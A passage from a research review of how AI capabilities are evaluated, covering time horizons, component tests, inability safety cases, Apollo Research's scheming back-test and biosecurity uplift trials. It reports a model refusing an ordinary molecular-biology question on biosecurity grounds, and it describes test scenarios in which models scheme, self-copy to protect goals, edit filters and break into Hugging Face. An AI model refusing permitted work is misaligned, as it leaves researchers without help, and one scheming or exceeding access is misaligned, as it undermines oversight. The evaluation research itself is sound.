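A shared factor is not evidence against bootstrapping either. Krakauer lists several explanations that psychologists have offered for *g* besides a single mental ability. Different tests may draw on overlapping sets of small skills, or abilities may strengthen each other as a person develops. If programming helped a model learn mathematics and mathematics helped it learn science, all three scores would rise together, and factor analysis could find one large factor. That factor would summarize the bootstrapping relations rather than cause the scores.

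### The length of task an agent can finish

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index. It is the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* usually gives it for a 50% success rate. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

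To estimate a horizon, METR pays experts to do many of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate by task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent's chance of success can still differ between tasks of about that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

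Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Correlations do not show such differences. If an agent's horizon doubled every few months in both programming and another kind of work, the two horizons would be almost perfectly correlated even if one was ten hours and the other was six minutes.

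Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). According to The Decoder, in May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to exceed 16 hours, though METR considered measurements above that point unreliable with the tasks it had. Part of the difficulty is that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others (METR, January 2026).

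*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours.

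In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier figures of a few hours.

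The update also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while all models a year earlier were clearly below it. Judgement may therefore be improving along with the other skills, but from a lower level, and there are too few of these tasks to measure how fast.

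### A cheap alarm and a harder test

Because capabilities rise together, evaluators can use a general index to decide when to run more expensive tests of weapons assistance and hacking. If a new model scores far above its predecessor, they have reason to run these tests even if nobody trained it for either capability. Zhu tested how well such an index predicts scores on benchmarks not included in it. For four benchmarks of professional and agent work, the average score on the other benchmarks predicted about 77% of the variance. The typical error was nearly half a standard deviation, which is small enough for deciding when to test but too large for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

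A general score can also predict time horizons. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, found that such a score accounted for 97.7% of the variance in the horizons of 14 reasoning models. He forecast 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had published a measurement, and METR then estimated its horizon at above 16 hours. The close fit is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because horizons and general scores both rise with release date. *General capability* adds that a shared measurement problem could explain why both measures seemed to accelerate in 2024.

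Predictions can be much worse outside benchmarks. Naam found that horizons extrapolated from index scores were dozens of times too long for real research work. According to Faisal, the horizons at 80% success in the companies' own work were only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. An alarm based on the index can also miss a specialised model, which may score low while being very capable in its own field, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so a protein-design tool would need its own tests. Conversely, a developer can raise a model's index score by training it for the benchmarks.

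The general factor makes it harder to justify a separate test of a bootstrapping capability. A test of AI research skill will probably predict chemistry, hacking and persuasion scores, but so will a test of almost anything else. The AI research test is worth running as a warning only if it predicts later capabilities better than the index does.

Zhu proposes two checks that evaluators could adapt. One removes the effect of release date and tests whether a new benchmark forms its own factor. The other tests whether several factors drawn from existing benchmarks predict the new one better than a single average does. His benchmarks of professional and agent work failed the first check, but several factors predicted them slightly better than the average did, explaining 81% of the variance rather than 77%. That advantage disappeared with a different prediction method. It was also slightly larger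 for the other eight benchmarks, so it was not specific to professional work.

Even a real improvement in prediction can be misleading, because an index measures the shared factor imperfectly. In the earlier example, where programming does nothing for chemistry, if the index has a correlation of 0.95 with the shared factor, programming and chemistry will still have a correlation of about 0.29 among models with the same index score. The programming score helps to predict chemistry only because it contains information about the shared factor that the index lacks.

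Evaluators could guard against this by adding a control test, such as one on literary history, that is as strongly related to the general factor but should not lead to new capabilities. If the control test improves the predictions as much as the research test does, the research test is probably just another measure of general ability. Evaluators would also need to predict later results, such as what an agent can do after a month with a fixed budget, instead of other scores from the same week. Comparing models released at about the same time would keep general progress from dominating the result, but it would leave only a few leading models.

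## What a test of a component can show

A general index can help evaluators decide when to examine a model more closely, but they still have to choose what to test. A component test measures one skill that a larger task requires, such as finding a flaw in a program. A full-task test measures whether a model can complete a task about as hard as the harmful one, such as breaking into a practice network and shutting down a simulated power plant. Component tests are cheaper, and evaluators can repeat them hundreds of times. But to draw a conclusion about the whole task from a component score, evaluators also need an argument about how the parts fit together. That argument is much stronger when the score is low, because the task requires that skill.

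### From benchmark comparisons to limit evals

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the AI industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes three common types of assessment. One of them, the relative capability assessment, compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer can conclude that no further biological testing is needed. The comparison takes only days because most of the tests are automated. But it can't show that the most concerning models, those well ahead of all their predecessors, are safe.

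A bottleneck assessment is a component test in which domain experts identify a skill whose absence now prevents severe harm, and testers check whether the model supplies it. If novices who try to make a biological weapon usually fail because they lack laboratory skill, testers might measure how well the model guides novices through laboratory procedures. The assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

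In a threat simulation assessment, people or agents carry out a large part of a threat scenario with harmless substitutes. Testers might give some novices access to the model and others only the internet, then compare how many finish. The Forum considers this the most direct measure of risk widely available, but it costs so much that developers may not be able to do it for every model. The task is also easier in some ways than a real attacker's, because the testers set the goal and provide the laboratory and materials. However, a trial with few participants can miss a real effect.

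Karnofsky defines a "limit eval" as the hardest evaluation that could, in principle, be run within a year or so. In one of his examples, the model has to guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. To test whether a model could help a state weapons programme, evaluators would instead recruit people with some expertise and have them attempt, with the model's help, work that normally takes top experts. He cites as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

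A model could pass a limit eval and still be unable to cause the harm, because a controlled test is easier than the real world. But Karnofsky argues that if a model passes, the developer should assume it may well have the dangerous capability and act accordingly, because no harder practical test is left. Even before running a limit eval, evaluators can use its description to find easier tests to run, covering skills that the limit eval requires. A model that fails those would probably fail the limit eval too.

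### Why a low score is stronger evidence

Suppose that nobody can complete a task without succeeding at skill *A*. Every successful attempt at the task then includes a success at *A*, so

P(whole task) ≤ P(*A*)

If a model succeeds at *A* in 10% of attempts, it can complete the whole task in at most 10%, however good it is at everything else.

High component scores set no such useful limit on whole-task performance. Suppose a task needs ten skills and the model succeeds at each 90% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how its failures overlap. The rate is 90% if the failures all fall in the same attempts, about 35% (0.9^10) if they are independent, and 0% if no two fall in the same attempt.

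An evaluator can rule out a harm by finding one necessary skill that the model lacks, but to show that the model can cause the harm, the evaluator has to test every necessary skill and whether the model can combine them. Qu's small model performed each of two operations perfectly but solved none of the problems that combined them.

The 10% limit depends on how the testers measured the skill. It applies to one attempt, so an attacker who can start again has a better chance. An agent that can detect a failed step may also retry it within a single attempt, so the component test should allow as many retries as the real task would. Even if a model fails all 20 runs of a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure down to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

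The test also must not be harder than the step it represents. A model that can't find a new flaw in well-defended software may still be able to use a published flaw that a hospital hasn't patched. If an attack needs only the published flaw, failing the harder test doesn't show that the model can't carry out the attack.

### Arguments from inability

Developers use this reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge the system safe. The inability argument is the simplest because the developer does not have to show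 that any safeguard works or predict how the system will behave.

To argue that a model is unable to cause harm, a team first works out how people or AI systems could use it to do so. For each plan, the team designs a safe proxy task that any system capable of the plan could also do. It then tries to get the model to do the proxy task, including by training it on human demonstrations. In one illustration by Clymer and colleagues, the plan is for an AI system to earn money and copy itself across the internet, and the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. This proxy is fairly weak because a system that could not open the account might earn money another way.

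Training on demonstrations can also fail to bring out an ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of a model that is poor at deriving exact solutions to physics problems but good at writing simulations that approximate them. If the demonstrations contain only exact derivations, training makes the model less likely to write simulations, and the testers underestimate what it can do.

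Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument about cyberattacks, which claims that a model is not capable enough to pose a serious risk. They start with the least demanding threats, such as a model that raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model can't do even that, they consider it unlikely to pose a serious risk in more demanding scenarios. From each threat they derive tasks for testing the model and specify how to measure its performance, alone and with a human user. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. The argument could fail because AI skills do not always develop in the order that human skills do. A model might be of little use to a beginner and still speed up one difficult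 part of an expert's work.

The argument also has to cover every threat that matters. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases* describes most tests of dangerous capabilities as following the same steps, some of them implicit. Evaluators draw a graph of the relevant capabilities and how they depend on each other, test those capabilities, and combine the results into a probability that the model can do the harmful task. In practice, they usually don't draw the graph or state the probabilities, and even if they did, they would have no agreed way to check that the graph was complete. They can leave a capability untested only if low scores on the others reliably predict a low score on it, and it is often unclear how abilities carry over from one task to another. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release for unfamiliar kinds of cyberattack, because evaluators can't write practice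 tasks for attacks that nobody has thought of.

Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence of safety, but expect the tests to stop providing such evidence before AI can automate half of all cognitive work, because an AI that could do that would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also expects developers to rely on inability arguments at first and on other arguments later.

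Developers were still using inability arguments in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

### When a necessary skill stops being necessary

Whether a skill is necessary depends on the system and its circumstances. Suppose a model succeeds at one step of a task 10% of the time, but its user can hire someone who succeeds 80% of the time. The maximum success rate for the whole task rises from 10% to 80%, although the model has not improved. For example, the models in *RepliBench* had trouble passing cloud companies' identity checks, but a human accomplice could pass the checks for them.

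A second route to the same result also raises the limit. If an agent can get past a step in two ways and succeeds at each 10% of the time, the limit is 20%, because

P(whole task) ≤ P(*A*₁) + P(*A*₂)

A third or fourth route would raise it further. Testers who measure only the most obvious route will therefore set the limit too low.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that two models can each fail a bottleneck assessment and still help an attacker who uses both, if one is good only at generating ideas and the other only at working out the details. It also warns that a model can fail with today's tools and pass with tools released a few months later, so it suggests that developers give their results an expiry date.

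Even a skill that seems necessary by definition may not be necessary. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases* treats the ability to reason about scheming as a prerequisite for harm from scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. A system can't decide to scheme unless it can work out that someone is overseeing it and that it would do better by playing along or evading them. But a malicious person could train a model to slip flaws into important software even if the model couldn't have come up with the plan itself. The paper's argument therefore covers only harm that starts with the model's own reasoning.

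Bootstrapping capabilities also weaken inability arguments, because a low score on chemistry limits what a system can do with chemistry only until it gains the missing skill. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that cannot develop a biological weapon when it is released, but continues to train on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers the steps it was missing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases* notes that a highly autonomous system could also obtain tools and access that its developer never gave it. Evaluators could test such a system better by giving it a budget, a deadline and permission to get help, then checking whether it could find any way past the step being tested. That would be slower and more expensive than an ordinary component test.

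Developers can allow for some of this with a margin of safety. They arrange a task in versions of increasing difficulty, from answering questions about a cyberattack to carrying one out from start to finish, and find the hardest version the model can do. If that is several versions short of the dangerous one, a somewhat better scaffold probably won't enable the model to do the dangerous one. To decide how large a margin is safe, developers have to judge how quickly tools will improve.

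### Apollo Research's back-test

Once models have advanced, evaluators can check whether their early-warning tests would have given a useful warning. Apollo Research did this for scheming. In May 2024, it built two sets of component tests, which it used to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. That December, it published direct tests of scheming. In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (July 2025), it reported how well the component tests predicted the results of the direct tests.

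One set of component tests covered self-reasoning. In a typical task, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter scrambles that word in everything the model writes. The model has to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The other set covered theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. For example, a user who wants to be surprised by the sex of their baby asks the model to order supplies for a party. The model has to read the doctor's email, place the right order, delete two emails that would spoil the surprise and avoid mentioning the baby's sex.

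The scheming tests gave a model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else. In one test, the model could protect its goal by copying itself to another computer. All the tests came in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. The easy version of the email task explained the filter and named the file that controlled it, while the hard version did not mention a filter.

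Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each evaluation. It first checked whether the easy, medium and hard versions of each task were in the right order of difficulty. On the component tests, scores were lower on the medium version than on the easy one in 75.9% of cases and higher in 8.3%. For the scheming tests, the figures were 55.3% and 7.9%. Many more scores were equal between the medium and hard versions, because many models scored zero on both.

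The component scores correlated with a general index of model capability at 0.82. The scheming scores correlated with it at 0.41, which was not statistically significant. If general capability were the only thing the two kinds of test had in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.82 × 0.41, or 0.34, and the component scores would account for about 11% of the variance in scheming scores. Apollo did not compare the component tests with the general index as predictors of scheming, so it is unclear whether the component tests added anything.

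Apollo fitted straight lines to predict scheming scores from component scores, but the fit was poor. It was better between the easy versions than between the medium or hard ones. These results also relied on hindsight, since nobody in 2024 could have known which versions would predict best.

A poor linear fit does not by itself refute the idea that scheming requires these skills. Suppose that models' scores on a necessary skill are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each model's score on the whole task is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to its score on the skill. No model scores higher on the task than on the skill, yet a straight line accounts for only 43% of the variance in task scores. A better check is whether models that did badly on the component tests did well on the scheming tests.

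### Misses and false alarms

For that check, an evaluator needs to choose an alarm threshold on the component test and decide what level on the target test counts as dangerous. The table shows an invented result for 20 models.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the dangerous level | 6 | 2 (misses) |
| Stays below it | 3 (false alarms) | 9 |

The test misses 2 of the 8 dangerous models, a miss rate of 25%, and raises false alarms for 3 of the 12 others, also 25%. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of the dangerous models but raise more false alarms. A low miss rate alone doesn't make a test useful, because a test that raised an alarm for every model would have no misses.

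A false alarm usually leads the developer to do some further testing, while a miss could lead it to release a dangerous model without safeguards. Apollo therefore cared more about misses. But a back-test with few models can't show that misses are rare. Even if the alarm had flagged all eight dangerous models in the example, the true miss rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds for each level of difficulty, hoping to find a rule such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the component tests scores above 0.1 on scheming". Some pairs gave few misses, but often only because they set the scheming threshold very high, such as at 0.85. Many of the pairs that would have been useful as an early warning produced misses. Apollo considered the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

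The hard versions were the least useful, and some were misleading. A component test can give early warning only if models do better on it than on the full task. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions but not the hard ones. Apollo attributes this to the hard tests often depending on one unusual insight. In the email task, for example, few models would think to check whether something was altering their own words, so even very capable models often scored zero. That task was harder than anything scheming required, so a model that failed it might still be able to scheme. This is a fault in the tests, and self-reasoning may still be necessary for scheming.

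Apollo's scheming tests measured propensity as well as ability. A model that could scheme but had no inclination to would score low, so if a component test correctly flagged its ability, the result would look like a false alarm. This makes the false alarms hard to interpret. The misses are much harder to explain this way, because a model that schemed in the test was clearly able to. Apollo also warns that the study is small and less rigorously analyzed than a published paper, that both sets of tests had flaws, and that other component tests might do better.

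Apollo recommends measuring the capability of interest directly wherever possible, and trying to build such a test before settling for a precursor. It acknowledges that this can't always be done with current models. If no model can yet do any part of the full task, every model scores zero, and the test can't show how close each one is to succeeding. Apollo also wants more research on predicting test results, and hopes that other evaluators will back-test their own suites.

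### Forecasting when a capability will appear

Developers can also look for precursors inside a model while it is training. Howe (2026) tried this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* with induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. For example, if a name followed a certain title earlier, the model predicts the same name when the title appears again. Induction depends on a simpler part of the network called a previous-token head, which connects each word or piece of a word to the one before it.

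Howe trained 30 very small models with identical settings but different random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. Models that formed the head earlier also gained induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Training loss predicted the order in which models gained induction equally well, but only a median of 50 steps ahead, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

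To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that would never gain induction. Ten learned from text without repetition, which gave them nothing to learn induction from, and five had a single layer, which cannot perform it. None raised an alarm. He then designed a language in which knowing the previous word was useful for another reason. The head, which is necessary for induction, now formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, and every alarm was false. Requiring an early sign of copying behaviour at the same time as the head removed the false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice.

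The 975-step lead also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Halving the learning rate made the lead more than twice as long. The ratio of the warning step to the induction step varied less. Over 80 runs, the warning typically came 84% of the way to induction, so a warning at step 5,000 would imply induction at about step 5,950. Howe fixed a forecast range based on this ratio, then tested it on five new models with a different learning rate. Induction fell within the range in all five.

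These predictions are much better than Apollo's, but the problem is also much easier. Induction is one simple ability, and researchers already knew which part of the network comes before it. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows of such a part. Howe could also train dozens of copies on a single graphics card, while a leading developer trains one very large model at a time. The developer has no versions that cannot gain the capability, so it can't measure false alarms. Leading developers also change their training methods constantly, and any change that affects the timing would require recalibration.

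### Predicting capability after a benchmark saturates

Component tests stop giving warning once every new model passes them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether new models' correct solutions to saturated problems can still be used to predict their capability on the remaining, harder ones. A problem counted as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it.

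The best method had a language model compare pairs of solutions, one from a new model and one from an older model whose capability was known. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The baseline was weak because every model had solved all the saturated problems, so it gave each new model the average capability of the older ones. A developer would normally expect a new model to be better than that, and a forecast that extended the past trend might have been harder to beat.

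The gain was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, but not in science or mathematics. In cybersecurity, hiding either the model's reasoning or its tool use roughly quadrupled the error. In coding, hiding the reasoning more than tripled the error, while hiding tool use made no difference. Companies often don't release their models' full reasoning, which limits what outside evaluators can do with the method. But even with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline on coding for all six closed models in the study, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

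The method was much less accurate for reasoning models, whose training had changed most. In a back-test on mathematics, the researchers used models from late 2024 to predict the capabilities of models from early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. The average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. Removing the reasoning from the solutions only about halved the reasoning models' error. The method underestimated all five reasoning models, and underestimating a capability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

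## Whether suites should target bootstrapping capabilities or end tasks

Component tests can miss dangerous models, but evaluators can't afford to run a full-task test of every harm on every model. They could spend most of a limited budget on bootstrapping capabilities, such as AI research skill and broad agency, or on end tasks, such as weapons assistance and cyberattacks. The argument for concentrating on bootstrapping capabilities has four premises:

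1. A few capabilities open many paths to harm.
2. These capabilities appear before the harms do.
3. Evaluators can test them more safely and cheaply than the harms.
4. Developers can tie safeguards to the results.

If the first premise is false, the suite will have large gaps. If one of the others is false, the suite may still detect a danger, but it may do so too late, use too many resources, or produce results that developers can't act on.

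### Many paths from a few capabilities

Evaluators cannot test everything a general model might do. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) points out that users can combine tasks however they like, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem, so the number of tests needed to cover every combination grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can differ. If tasks differed in ten respects, with five settings for each, there would be almost 9.8 million versions. Burden recommends measuring the underlying capabilities that explain performance on many tasks, so that evaluators can predict how a model will do on tasks they haven't tested.

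This is a good argument for measuring capabilities, but knowledge of virology is a capability too. The premise also requires that a few general capabilities matter for most harms. Laboratory planning offers some evidence for this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real biology projects up to the point of a decision, then asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose better. If poor judgement about what to do next is the main obstacle, better judgement could help an agent in many fields at once. But the benchmark has only 20 tasks, and the judgement they require may be specific to biology.

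The most serious objection is that some harms depend on specific knowledge, which a model could lack however good it is at everything else.

### Removing hazardous biology from the training text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from general ability. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, all on the same total amount of text. One model learned from ordinary text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents that contained terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

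The researchers then asked questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general ability, including on a knowledge test covering 53 subjects outside the relevant parts of biology. They also strongly resisted relearning the missing material during 10,000 steps of further training, which suggests that they lacked the knowledge rather than just failing to show it.

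The filtered and unfiltered models would have scored almost the same on a suite that tested only general skills, even though they differed greatly in hazardous knowledge. For models that answer from memory, this is strong evidence against relying on general tests alone.

But the filtered models recovered much of what they lacked when given documents. They performed well on a test of 1,000 questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer. An agent that can find and understand the right document could therefore make up for some missing knowledge, which is a simple case of acquiring a capability through general skills.

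The experiment doesn't show how large this effect could be. The researchers chose the passages, so the models did not have to search for them or decide which to trust, and they only had to answer questions. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who has a search tool can use it without the model's help. A larger agent that can search for hours might get much more out of the same documents. Evaluators who want to know whether filtering has worked therefore need to test the domain itself, both with and without search.

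### Physical skill and the laboratory trials

Some harms also require physical skill, which no purely digital test can measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial of whether AI can make up for a lack of that skill, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had leading mid-2025 models without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of a more dangerous process. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

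So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of the time did not help novices enormously, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, but they had only eight and ten participants, too few to show whether the models gave a modest benefit.

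Written tests had suggested a larger effect. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Evidently, knowing the answers or having a model that could supply them was not enough for laboratory work.

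*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice from the models contributed to the novices' failures, alongside the more obvious explanation that they lacked practical skill. It re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. According to the notebooks, only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%. Many of the others had failed at a step that needed only computer analysis, where the models often gave wrong answers. Models from 2026 avoid several of those mistakes.

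This weakens the objection about physical skill, because better models could remove part of the difficulty even if novices' manual skills stayed the same. Only another trial could show how much newer models would help. The AI company Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company also ran a trial in which novices only wrote plans, with help from either its model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Because the sample was small and included an outlier, Reflection concluded only that neither model gave novices material help.

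Machines can also take over some of the manual work. In Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues' *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents wrote programs for liquid-handling robots, and every agent outperformed the median human expert. Scripts from one model worked on a real robot. Someone with access to such a robot might be able to replace some laboratory skill with an agent's coding skill, though other people would still have to maintain the robot and supply its materials.

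A trial that recruits only novices may miss the people whom AI helps most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers.

### Dangerous tools without agency

Specialised tools are a clearer exception to the premise that a few general capabilities open most paths to harm. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article on AI and biological weapons, describes how researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery system and obtained 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The system did not plan, use a computer or pursue a goal of its own, so it would have scored zero on a test of broad agency.

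It is harder to judge how dangerous such tools are, because a design is only a starting point. Impressive designs may also be less original than they seem. When researchers used a model trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria, news reports described the results as new. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) disputes this, comparing the genome model to a model that has read a famous poem many times and retells it in slightly different words.

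A tool without agency requires its own test because its user may be a trained chemist who needs no agent. Someone who favours bootstrapping targets could reply that such a tool needs a capable user, so evaluators should concentrate on the agents that might use it, but testing those agents would not cover the chemist's use of the tool.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

Karnofsky's case for testing AI research first is partly about timing. He applied the same reasoning to his whole list of thresholds, leaving out some capabilities because another one seemed likely to give early warning of them.

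A warning based on bootstrapping capabilities can come too early to be useful. Developers sell models that can write programs, use tools and finish long tasks, so an evaluation of these skills might flag almost any useful model. Suppose, with invented figures, that two of 12 new models are dangerous and the evaluation flags ten, including both dangerous ones. A flagged model then has a 20% chance of being dangerous, compared with 17% for a model chosen at random, so the developer has learned almost nothing about which models need attention.

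Evaluators could raise the threshold from whether an agent can program to whether it can gain a capability it lacks within a fixed budget, or speed up research as much as a large team would. Fewer models would meet it, but the warning would come later, perhaps after the first harms were already possible. Nobody has shown that any threshold gives a warning that is both selective and early. Apollo Research's attempt to find one for scheming gave unacceptable error rates, although those tests covered narrower skills than broad agency.

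The alarm could still help evaluators decide when to run further tests, as a general index can, but those tests would have to include end tasks.

### The price and safety of a test

Tests of an AI's ability to do AI research seem much easier to run than tests of its ability to help with weapons. An agent can try to speed up a training program without endangering anyone, and the evaluators can usually publish what it did. *BioTIER* (2026) says that studies of how much AI helps people with hazardous biology are expensive, slow and ethically constrained.

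The difference in working time can be very large. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues attended an average of 37 four-hour laboratory sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours across all participants. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

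This comparison is unequal, however, because METR ran a short test of one research task, while Hong and colleagues tried to reproduce much of a long process. Realistic tests of AI research are also expensive, and a biology questionnaire is very cheap. A test's price depends more on its realism than on whether it covers a bootstrapping capability or a harm.

Short tests of harmful knowledge also have problems. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to remove the questions that models could answer without reading them. Short research tests can have similar flaws, so neither kind is automatically better.

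The safety advantage also shrinks as tests of bootstrapping become more realistic. A coding exercise is harmless, but testing whether an agent can gain a capability it lacks may require giving it money, internet access and permission to get help. An agent with those things could affect people outside the test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Evaluators can use practice networks and simulated sellers instead, but then they learn less about what the agent would do with real ones.

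### Choosing a safeguard

Developers often cannot tell from a result about general skill which safeguard to add. If a model becomes much better at long tasks, the developer could make it refuse more questions about biology, check the identity of customers who use it for hacking, or limit how long it can work unsupervised. The developer cannot use the test result to choose among these, and adding all of them could make the model much less useful.

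Safeguards that are too broad already cause problems for researchers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post by a researcher in the field, describes a question about preparing samples for clinical use. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered in full. In a notice shown in another session, Anthropic explained that Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. This is one person's experience, and Anthropic did not say in the notice whether it had found a particular increase in biological ability. But it illustrates how a developer could hinder many users by responding to a general improvement with restrictions in one subject.

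A test in a particular domain supports narrower restrictions. For example, OpenAI makes its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind available only to eligible organisations through a trusted-access programme (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). A finding about biological capability is a reason for that restriction, but a high score on a programming benchmark would not be.

Even within one domain, a single score is a poor guide to how well a model's safeguards work. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 commercial models on their hazardous knowledge of chemistry and biology, how well they resisted persistent requests for dangerous help, and how useful their answers were to an attacker when they did comply. The correlations between these measures ranged from about 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted. Developers therefore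 have to test safeguards as well as capabilities.

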